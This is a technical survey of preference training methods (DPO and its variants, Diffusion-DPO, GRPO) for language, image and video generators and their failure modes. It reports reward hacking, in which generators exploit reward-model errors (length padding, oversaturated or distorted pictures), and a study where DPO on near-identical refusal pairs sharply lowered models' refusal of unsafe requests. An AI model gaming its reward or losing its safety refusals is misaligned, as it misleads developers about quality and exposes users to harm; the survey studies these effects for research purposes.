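Some decline in the probability of the chosen outputs is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these outputs first, so they resemble samples from it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the average log ratio over samples from the reference model is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Any departure from the reference model therefore lowers the average log-probability of its samples. In their experiments, win rates rose at first as the chosen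 outputs became less probable, and fell only later. A developer who sees this decline needs to find out which outputs are becoming more probable.

Razin and colleagues first tested a simple case in which a model read a statement and answered with one token whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred token, they ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

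Displacement comes from how a language model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with one representing the context so far. Suppose the token vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents negative meaning. To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the context vector in the direction of their difference, (−1, 1). This changes the scores by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but both fall relative to "Yes". Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the score of "No", so displacement occurs only when the change in the context vector has the larger effect.

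For longer answers, the same analysis gives each pair a similarity score. The score is the dot product of the two answers' summed context vectors, minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, and ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

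### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

The most worrying result is that safety training with DPO can make models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each request and marked refusals as better than compliant answers. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and the researchers used the preference model PairRM to choose the preferred one. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out requests.

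This resembles the "No" and "Never" case, with two refusals in place of two negative words. Training only on pairs of compliant answers did similar damage. The dataset was extreme because most of its pairs were near-ties on the only quality that mattered. The researchers note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless there. It is riskier where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO worsened mathematics and reasoning, and gives the small number of correct answers as a reason.

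### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another place the lost probability can go. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step on the scores raises each other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The second and third tokens have lost probability to the first, although neither was rejected in any pair. The same step against the 30% token would have lowered the 9% token only to about 7%, so the side effect is worse when the rejected output was already unlikely.

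The upward push on the chosen output would cancel the downward push on the rejected one if both acted on the same context. They usually don't, because after the first few words the two answers have different text before each token.

Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of different types of answer during DPO in small Pythia and Qwen models trained on 5,000 pairs. Every type they followed became less probable, including rewordings of the chosen answer. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the model's top choices at each token position along the chosen answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. These top choices need not form a good answer, and a model that gives them too much probability tends to repeat phrases. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same pattern in Pythia-410M, with the largest drops in probability among outputs that were already improbable.

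The fall is also spread very unevenly across an answer's tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured how DPO changed the log-probability of each token under Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most changes were smaller than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest drop in an answer was typically around 10, which divides that token's probability by about 22,000. So a few tokens can account for much of an answer's lost probability. This helps explain how a generator can improve while its chosen training outputs become less probable.

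### The price of holding the chosen output up

The obvious remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen output to the DPO loss. A related method, DPO-Positive (DPOP), adds a penalty only when the chosen output becomes less probable than under the reference model. Im and colleagues propose a third, N-DPO, which penalizes changes in the combined probability of the two outputs, adjusted for length. They trained three models on UltraFeedback with each loss. In each cell, the first number is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, and the second is the average change in points over seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

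| Training | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 / −2.8 | 21.7 / −3.3 | 9.0 / −1.6 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1 / +3.9 | 4.1 / +0.5 | 2.7 / −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2 / +0.8 | 15.9 / +1.4 | 4.4 / +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −1.0 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 9.9 / +0.7 |

The SFT term removed some or all of DPO's gain in answer quality for all three models. Llama probably collapsed to 4.1% because the term trained it to imitate answers worse than its own. The Delta Learning researchers saw the same effect when they ran SFT on UltraFeedback's weaker answers. An SFT term therefore makes most sense when the chosen outputs are good enough to copy. DPOP preserved scores on the general tests but kept little or none of the improvement that preference training was supposed to bring. N-DPO did best overall here, but its inventors ran the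 comparison, and it adds another setting to tune. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence in the derivation of DPO.

Developers can filter out the pairs that cause the problem. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores. DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates more than DPO with an SFT term on all the data. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. A developer who filters this way throws out at least 85% of the labels and has to rescore the pairs for each new model. The raw score also tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, so filtering on it would favor long chosen answers. The researchers used a length-normalized score to avoid this.

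*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult pairs are too useful to discard. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and trains with a curriculum. In a test on Llama 3 8B, MixDPO outperformed both DPOP and DPO with an SFT term.

Before DPO, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the rejected outputs as well as the chosen ones. The rejected outputs then start from a higher probability, so pushing them down causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. Both win rates had fallen by the sixth pass. The method is poorly suited to safety data because it would first train the model to write harmful answers.

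Sampling fresh pairs from the generator should reduce squeezing for the same reason, since an output the model has just produced is rarely an improbable one. But it also makes the two outputs in a pair more likely to be nearly the same, and the pairs that undid the refusals were themselves sampled from the models being trained. A developer who uses fresh sampling has to generate and judge outputs in every round, and probably also needs to skip prompts for which all the samples are of one kind.

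### Longer answers

A judge's slight preference for longer answers can have a large effect on the generator. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, which is an odds ratio of 1.22. With β = 0.1, this ratio is raised to the tenth power in the optimal generator. The odds of producing the longer answer rather than the shorter one are then about 7.4 times what they were under the reference model.

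Models also learn length easily. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so if training makes every token in two answers 1% more probable, a 300-token answer gains about 3 in log-probability and a 200-token answer about 2. When the chosen answers are mostly the longer ones, this change alone lowers the loss. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted the implicit rewards of a model's own outputs much better for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than for versions with 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters, and better when training kept the model close to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies on simple features.

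One remedy builds length into the loss. The margin becomes

βh + α(|y_w| − |y_l|),

where h is again the difference between the two log ratios. With α = 0.01 and a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer, the second term is 1, which by itself predicts a 73% chance of winning. The generator then has less left to learn from that pair. Rafailov and colleagues tested such a loss on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Win rates corrected for length improved, but the model did worse than one with ordinary DPO when both stayed close to the reference model. Quality also still declined when training went too far, possibly even more than before. Length is evidently only one of the features that DPO can exaggerate.

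SimPO averages log-probability over tokens, which removes the advantage that longer answers get from summing over more tokens. Longer answers can still win comparisons, however, because the judge still prefers them.

Evaluation also needs to correct for length, since a benchmark's judge may favor longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 fits a statistical model to the judge's decisions, with the difference in length as one input, and its adjusted win rate is what the model predicts when that difference is zero. The adjustment can change the conclusion. In tests by Im and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's raw win rate fell slightly after DPO, from 25.1% to 24.2%, while its adjusted rate rose from 18.8% to 21.7%. For OLMo, switching from DPO to N-DPO added 3.7 points to the raw rate but only 0.9 to the adjusted one. The drawback is that some long answers win because they include something the user needed,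 and a formula based on length can't fully separate those from padded answers.

### Quality that peaks and then declines

Reward hacking was first a problem in the two-stage method, where reinforcement learning finds outputs that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on pairs labelled by the gold model, then tracked the gold score while optimizing a generator against the second model. The gold score followed a regular curve as the generator moved away from its starting point.

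DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that it would behave the same way. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the results with the human-written summaries in the dataset. With every loss, the win rate rose with KL divergence from the reference model up to a point and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues had fitted the curve

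R = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. It also fitted the direct methods. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The exact shape is uncertain, since a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

With loose constraints, most runs of the largest model performed best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model, and its performance declined almost immediately. IPO declined least, probably because its target margin is finite.

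These experiments date from 2024 and used models that were small even then. Newer work adds evidence that the damage can appear in skills the judge doesn't assess. After one pass of DPO on UltraFeedback, the Llama model in the table above had a higher adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but its score fell by 9.5 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and by 9.6 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam, rose by 4.7.

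Early stopping is the simplest remedy to describe, but it is awkward to carry out. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's win rate and either its training loss or the accuracy of its implicit rewards. Choosing the stopping point therefore means generating outputs at several checkpoints, having a judge compare them, and testing whatever else the model should still be able to do.

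Raising β keeps the generator closer to the reference model, but the best value depends on the pairs. In results that Fan and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the win rate from 7% to 31% on pairs with a wide gap in quality but lowered it from 43% to 33% on pairs with a narrow gap.

Adding a margin is no safer, since a large SimPO margin cut the win rate on narrow-gap pairs to nearly zero, as described earlier. A margin also doesn't prevent displacement. Fan and colleagues plotted the rewards during training with α-DPO, which varies SimPO's margin from pair to pair, and the rewards of both the chosen and the rejected outputs fell.

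### Requests unlike the training pairs

A generative model may learn the preferences in its dataset without learning the reasons for them. The 2023 DPO summarizer, trained on Reddit posts, did much worse against human-written summaries when it was tested on news articles. Part of that drop may come from the news data having better human-written summaries.

The implicit rewards also generalize imperfectly. Im and colleagues trained their three models with DPO on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, and checked whether the implicit rewards ranked held-out pairs correctly. Accuracy was 71–81% on UltraFeedback, 64–68% on HelpSteer2, and 53–60% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where guessing gives 50%. Humans labeled the other two datasets, so the drops combine the effects of unfamiliar requests and a different judge. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since real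 users' requests and judgments both differ from those in the training data.

Changing the loss seems to help less than changing the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that, in their earlier study of preference training under domain shift, how a model was adapted to the new domain mattered more than the preference loss.

### Less likely or gone

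Preference training can make a bad behavior rare without removing it. In theory, the optimal generator multiplies each output's reference probability by a positive number, so every output the reference model could produce remains possible. Kim and colleagues prove that a minimizer of the DPO loss also gives some probability to every output in the data that the reference model could produce. In practice, the probability may be so small that nobody will ever see the output. But a fault that remains in one answer out of 1,000 will still appear about 1,000 times in a million answers.

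The refusal experiment supports the same conclusion. The two models had already learned to refuse most unsafe requests, but a short run of DPO on their own answers made them comply. The models themselves generated all the answers in the dataset, including the compliant ones, so the ability to comply must have survived the earlier safety training.

A model can also have a good behavior before training makes it common. Karouzos and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to OLMo 3 7B before and after post-training. The base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, and the finished reasoning model 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, every model they tested found at least one correct answer to 94–97% of the problems. Post-training, which included SFT and reinforcement learning as well as DPO, mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Training may sometimes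 erase an ability, but a developer shouldn't assume that an unwanted behavior is gone because a test no longer brings it out.

### Answers that all come out alike

Preference training tends to make a model's outputs less varied, partly because a small β can make the model almost always choose an answer that only a modest majority of judges prefer, as in the 60–40 example in the previous section. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes this point about both RLHF and DPO. Judges' preference for familiar answers also reduces variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favor answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct answers.

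A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose the score of equally good answers rises by 0.1 for each unit of log-probability under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the optimal generator squares the reference probabilities and rescales them. If one typical answer starts at 50% and five others at 10% each, the typical one rises to 83%. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the judges themselves have this preference.

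How much of the loss in diversity comes from preference training depends on the training before it. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks at each stage of OLMo 3's training and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Instruct version lost 38% of the base model's diversity in SFT and another 23% in DPO. The Think version, which was trained on the reasoning of just two other models, lost 62% in SFT and only 4% in DPO, apparently because little was left to lose. Both ended with slightly over a third of the original diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that attributes the loss to DPO rather than SFT, which may be because the model studied had more varied SFT data.

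Some of the lost diversity is only wrong answers. When the researchers compared correct answers alone, less than 10% of the fall in diversity remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 57–64% remained on mathematics and 83% on following precise instructions. For stories, both finished models lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet an AI judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. Someone reading a single story benefits, but will notice how similar the stories are after reading many.

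The loss of variety also weakens methods that rely on repeated attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's mathematics score by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, though the Think model had much less room to improve. Varied wording can hide the problem, since the finished models' stories used a wider range of words but became more similar in meaning.

*Diverse Preference Learning* proposes splitting the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that discourages outputs the reference model finds improbable. If α is the weight of the first and β the weight of the second, the optimal generator is proportional to

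π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) exp(r(x, y) / α).

With α = 1, the generator no longer exaggerates a 60–40 preference between two answers that were equally likely to begin with. But if β stays at 0.1, an output that was a million times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only four times less likely, before accounting for rewards. Many outputs that unlikely are nonsense, so a developer can recover only part of the lost variety this way before quality suffers.

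## Preference training of image and video generators

Image and video generators can learn from the same kind of comparisons as language models do. DPO is harder to apply, however, because it needs the probability of each output under two models, and the most common image generators can't readily compute the probability of a finished picture.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, random noise ε is mixed into each picture x₀ to make a noisy copy x_t, where t is the noise level. A neural network learns to predict ε from x_t, t and the prompt by minimizing the squared error. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of T steps. Many sequences of intermediate images can end in the same picture, so the picture's probability is a sum over all of them. According to *Direct Diffusion Score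 Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025), this sum makes DPO's log ratio intractable.

Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, use a close relative called flow matching. In its usual form, the noisy image lies on a straight line between the picture and the noise:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

where x₁ is the noise. The network predicts the velocity x₁ − x₀, which is the direction of that line. Generation then follows the predicted velocity backwards, from noise at t = 1 to a picture at t = 0.

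Autoregressive image generators produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, the way a language model produces text, so they can use the ordinary DPO loss.

### Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models in 2023. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, restate the derivation, which takes four steps:

1. Replace the probability of the picture with that of a whole denoising path, from pure noise to the picture. A path's probability is a product over its steps, so its log ratio is a sum over steps.
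2. The loss now has an average over possible paths inside −log σ. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. Moving the average outside gives an upper bound, which training can lower by sampling one step at a time.
3. Nobody knows which path the model would have taken to a given picture. The method therefore adds noise to the picture and treats the noisy copy as a point on the path.
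4. Each denoising step follows a normal distribution whose center depends on the predicted noise. Its log-probability therefore becomes a squared prediction error.

Because of the third step, the final loss is an approximation to an upper bound. Let e(w) be the squared error of the model in training on a noisy copy of the chosen picture, and e_ref(w) the reference model's error on the same copy. With e(l) and e_ref(l) as the errors on the rejected picture, the loss is

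−log σ(−βTλ(t) [(e(w) − e_ref(w)) − (e(l) − e_ref(l))]).

The first difference is negative when the model in training denoises the chosen picture better than the reference model does, and the second is positive when it denoises the rejected picture worse than the reference model does. β has a minus sign in front of it because a low error stands in for a high probability. As in ordinary DPO, β scales the comparison with the reference model. The factor T accounts for using one randomly chosen step to represent all T steps, and λ(t) can weight some noise levels more than others.

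Suppose βTλ(t) is 200 and the reference model's errors are 0.100 on the chosen picture and 0.120 on the rejected one. If training changes the errors to 0.098 and 0.123, the bracketed term is −0.005, the modelled win probability is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313.

The loss would be the same if the errors rose to 0.103 and 0.128, even though the model would then be worse at denoising both pictures. This is the image version of likelihood displacement. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) notes that the loss does not guarantee that the error on the chosen picture will fall, and attributes the problem to gradients from the two pictures that are misaligned and vary with the noise level.

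For flow models, the errors in the formula are errors in predicting the velocity. *ColorFLUX* (2026), which colors old photographs, also multiplies β by (1 − t)².

### Pick-a-Pic and the reward models

The best-known public dataset of image comparisons was collected from people making pictures for themselves. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free web application in which a user types a prompt, sees two pictures and picks one or declares a tie. A new picture then replaces the rejected one, and the comparisons continue until the user changes the prompt. The researchers recruited users through social media, required them to log in and banned those who judged unreasonably fast. By the time of the paper, they had collected 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users. The second version of the dataset, which most later work uses, has about 900,000 training pairs for 58,000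 prompts.

They used the data to train PickScore, a reward model based on CLIP, a network that turns texts and images into comparable vectors. The score is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the picture's, times a constant. Its loss is close to InstructGPT's reward-model loss, except that a tie counts as half a win for each picture. On 500 held-out comparisons, with half a point for some ties, the accuracies were:

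| Judge | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 56.8% |
| CLIP without preference training | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| HPS | 66.7% |
| Human experts | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman, but the experts it outperformed were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the user had in mind. Someone who wants a gloomy castle but types only "castle" will reject a sunny one for a reason no outsider can see. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also noticed that PickScore often chose a more attractive picture than CLIP did, sometimes one that followed the prompt less closely.

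Human Preference Score (HPS) is another version of CLIP trained on human rankings of pictures. ImageReward serves the same purpose but uses a different vision-language network, and UnifiedReward uses a large multimodal language model. Most experiments on image generators are now evaluated with these models, which makes it hard to tell whether a generator's pictures are better or only score higher.

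Human comparisons of videos take longer to collect than comparisons of images. Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) report in *Reg-DPO* that professional annotators spent about 20 seconds on each five-second video and took about ten days to label 9,788 pairs. Only 10.9% of the data had both a clear difference between the two videos and a preferred video of good quality. Early work on video scored single frames with image reward models, which can't detect flickering or impossible movement. Newer reward models such as VideoAlign, VisionReward and LiFT are vision-language models trained on many human ratings of videos.

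### What Diffusion-DPO achieved

In the original work, human raters preferred Stable Diffusion XL trained with Diffusion-DPO to the same model without that training. Stability AI soon used the method for Stable Diffusion 3. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, describe a short final stage that froze the original weights and trained small added matrices, for 4,000 steps on the 2-billion-parameter model and 2,000 on the 8-billion-parameter one. In a study with 128 prompts and about three voters per comparison, people preferred the DPO versions of both models for overall quality and for following the prompt.

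The larger model's score on GenEval rose from 0.68 to 0.71. This benchmark uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. The model's score for counting rose from 0.66 to 0.73 and for colors from 0.74 to 0.83, but its score for position fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

Diffusion-DPO looks weaker next to plain imitation. Kang and colleagues trained the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic in several ways and had five automatic judges compare the results with the untrained model. These are some of the win rates, in percent:

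| Training | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetic score | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80.0 | 84.2 | 82.4 | 76.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 80.4 | 72.0 | 64.4 | 69.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO with their changes | 90.0 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 78.8 |

SFT probably did so well because many Pick-a-Pic pictures came from models newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so imitating them was enough to improve it. A current generator would gain less from imitating them.

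Kang and colleagues made two changes. The first is to update the reference model during training. Replacing it with the current model every 32 training steps ruined the pictures, because the reference drifted along with the model being trained. They therefore stop updating the reference once it has moved a set distance from the original. The second is to give more weight to the early, noisy steps of generation, when a diffusion model settles the layout of a picture before adding texture. The implicit rewards were much smaller in these early steps. Sampling these steps more often and giving them a larger λ(t) increases the influence of preferences about layout.

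### Which pairs, and which part of the picture

Another variant of Diffusion-DPO, Curriculum-DPO, changes the order of the training pairs. A reward model first ranks several pictures for each prompt. Training starts with pairs that are far apart in the ranking and moves on to closer ones, so the generator learns obvious differences before subtle ones. The ranking depends entirely on the reward model, which is most likely to be wrong about close pairs.

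Human labels are also noisy, as the experts' 68% suggests, and some of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the binary label with a graded one, such as 70–30, which gives the margin between the two images a finite target.

A preference for one whole picture over another also doesn't show which part of the picture people preferred. In *ToPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of the prompt "a robot with black visor and number 42 on its chest". One picture may be preferred only because the number is legible, but Diffusion-DPO applies the preference evenly across the picture, including the background, pose and lighting, and across every noise level. Earlier methods used masks or extra vision models to find the important regions, or trained a separate reward model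 to score individual steps.

ToPO gets its weights from the frozen reference model, which Diffusion-DPO already requires. It adds the same noise to both pictures and compares the reference model's errors at each location. If the errors at one location are 0.1 and 0.4, that location gets a value of 0.3, whichever picture was preferred. Repeating the calculation at four noise levels shows at which level the pictures differ most. Two pictures generated from the same prompt differ almost everywhere, so ToPO also uses the model's attention maps, which link words in the prompt to regions of the picture. Regions linked to words on which the pictures differ, such as "42", get more weight.

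With equal training on Stable Diffusion XL, blind raters preferred ToPO to Diffusion-DPO in 63.3–70.7% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues report that the advantage shrank or vanished in control runs with flattened or shuffled weights, which suggests that the placement of the weights matters. Still, an error gap only shows where the reference model's error differs between two pictures, so it can't reveal that a rater disliked something the prompt didn't mention, such as an ugly background.

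### Keeping video training stable

Ordinary DPO can make a video generator collapse. Du and colleagues observed that the loss dropped abruptly while the prediction errors on both the preferred and the rejected video grew, and the output became a grid-like blur. They argue that video is especially vulnerable because each output has so many dimensions in which errors can grow.

Reg-DPO adds an SFT term, r · e(w), to the DPO loss, where e(w) is the model's error on the chosen video. By default, r equals the weight that DPO currently gives the pair. The chosen video's error therefore has twice the weight of the rejected video's error in the gradient, and both weights shrink as the model learns the pair.

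The chosen videos are real footage, and the rejected ones are the generator's versions of the same scene, made from the same text and reference frame. Building these pairs requires no annotators. The pairs also suit an SFT term, because real footage is normally better than the generator's output. The drawback is that every pair contrasts real video with generated video, and that difference is only part of what viewers care about.

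Du and colleagues trained Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model, and report that Reg-DPO beat existing methods in human evaluations and on VBench, an automated video benchmark. Most earlier work on DPO for video used models with around 2 billion parameters.

### Reinforcement learning for flow models

Reinforcement learning requires varied attempts at the same prompt and a probability for each action. A diffusion model provides both if it adds fresh noise at every denoising step. Early methods such as DDPO treated each of these steps as an action. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *DanceGRPO* that these methods became unstable with more than about 100 prompts.

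Flow models pose a further problem because their usual sampler is deterministic. Once the starting noise is fixed, so is the picture. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solve this by adding randomness to every step in a way that keeps the overall distribution of images the same at each noise level. If v is the predicted velocity, the new step is

x_next = x_t + [v + (σ²/2t)(x_t + (1 − t)v)]Δt + σ√|Δt| ε,

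where Δt is negative because t runs from 1 to 0, and σ sets the amount of randomness. The expression x_t + (1 − t)v is the model's estimate of the original noise x₁. Each step therefore removes a little more of the old noise than usual and puts fresh noise in its place.

The next image now follows a normal distribution with a known center and spread, so its probability is easy to compute. GRPO then works much as it does for text, with a group of images for each prompt and denoising steps in place of tokens. The KL penalty reduces to a squared difference between the velocities that the trained model and the reference model predict.

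Too little noise makes the pictures in a group nearly alike, which slows learning, while far too much makes them so poor that they earn no reward. Liu and colleagues also found that training works with rough pictures. Using 10 denoising steps during training and the normal 40 afterwards made training over four times faster without lowering the final reward.

Their most striking results come from rewards that a program can check. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval rose from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at writing requested text in a picture rose from 59% to 92%. The training prompts followed GenEval's own templates, so part of the gain could have come from learning those templates. But the model's score also rose from 64% to 90% on kinds of objects missing from its training. Training on pictures of two to four objects raised its accuracy with five or six from 13% to 48%.

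DanceGRPO, which appeared in the same month, applies a similar conversion to diffusion and flow models and extends it to video. All outputs in a group start from the same noise, because different starting noise led to instability and reward hacking in video. When Xue and colleagues used DanceGRPO to train the video model HunyuanVideo, its VideoAlign score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 for visual quality and from 1.37 to 3.85 for motion. VideoAlign also supplied the training rewards, so these gains are stronger evidence of successful optimization than of better videos.

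Both methods evaluate only the finished output and give every denoising step the same credit. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists this among the main difficulties, and *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) is one of several attempts to assign credit step by step.

The compute required is another difficulty, especially for video. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) and *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both avoid the random sampler. The second method instead randomly varies which parts of the image or video the network attends to. It generates two outputs with everything else held the same, and the difference between their rewards is used to update the model. On the video model Wan2.2, this training took 24.1 GPU-hours, compared with 75.4 for Flow-GRPO and 102.3 for DanceGRPO,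 and gave the best overall VBench score of the three.

### DPO against GRPO

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo et al., 2025) compares DPO and GRPO on Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator. Both methods used the same 5,600 prompts, the same reward models and four images per prompt. For DPO, the best and worst of the four images formed a preference pair. The training prompts came from T2I-CompBench, which has long descriptions of complex scenes. The study used GenEval's short prompts to test how well the training transferred.

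| Judge during training | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| T2I-CompBench's own metrics | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

DPO scored higher than GRPO on familiar kinds of prompts with every judge, usually by three to eight points. GRPO scored higher on unfamiliar kinds, but only by one or two points, which may partly be due to chance. With HPS or ImageReward as the judge, DPO slightly lowered the model's GenEval score. Repeating DPO in rounds further raised the model's score on familiar prompts but eventually worsened transfer to unfamiliar ones.

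Janus-Pro computes exact token probabilities, so DPO on this model doesn't need the approximations in Diffusion-DPO. Xue and colleagues found the opposite order on a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, where GRPO raised the HPS score from 0.239 to 0.365 and DPO raised it only to 0.241. HPS was also the training reward, which favors the method that optimizes it most directly.

More recent work has mostly compared reinforcement learning methods with one another, so the question remains open for current diffusion and flow models. For a developer with a fixed set of human comparisons and little computing power, DPO is the practical choice. GRPO makes more sense when a reliable automatic judge exists, such as for counting objects or spelling words. If the judge is unreliable, a method that is good at raising its scores can do so by exploiting its mistakes.

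### Oversaturated colors and extra limbs

Reward hacking in pictures is often easy to see. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Janus-Pro model with different judges and tracked how other scores changed. With HPS as the judge, the pictures became garish and oversaturated and matched the prompt less well. With an object detector, the scenes became simple and centered on the objects, and scores for beauty and human preference fell. All the judges failed to prevent distorted objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

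To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had labeled one picture as clean and the other as visibly flawed. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs and the flawed one in 94, only slightly better than chance. An aesthetic score was higher for the flawed picture in 118 pairs, and the object detector gave both pictures equal scores in 143. These scores therefore often fail to penalize a generator for flaws such as an extra arm.

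GRPO can amplify a weak reward model's errors because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two groups of four pictures. Scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 give the same advantages, although the differences between them may be only noise in the reward model.

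Their remedy drops the division within each group, raises the size of each score difference to a power above 1, and then rescales over the whole batch. With a power of 2, a difference ten times larger has a hundred times the effect. FLUX scored 0.54 on GenEval after they trained it with DanceGRPO and 0.67 after they trained it with their version. Other studies report a score of about 0.66 for FLUX before such training, so the method seems to have prevented damage more than it improved the model.

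Combining rewards also helps. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS alone, its HPS rose but its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Pictures from models trained this way tended to look "oily". Adding a CLIP reward for matching the prompt raised the GenEval score to 0.687 but reduced the HPS gain. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with an object detector only partly solved the problem, since both miss distorted shapes.

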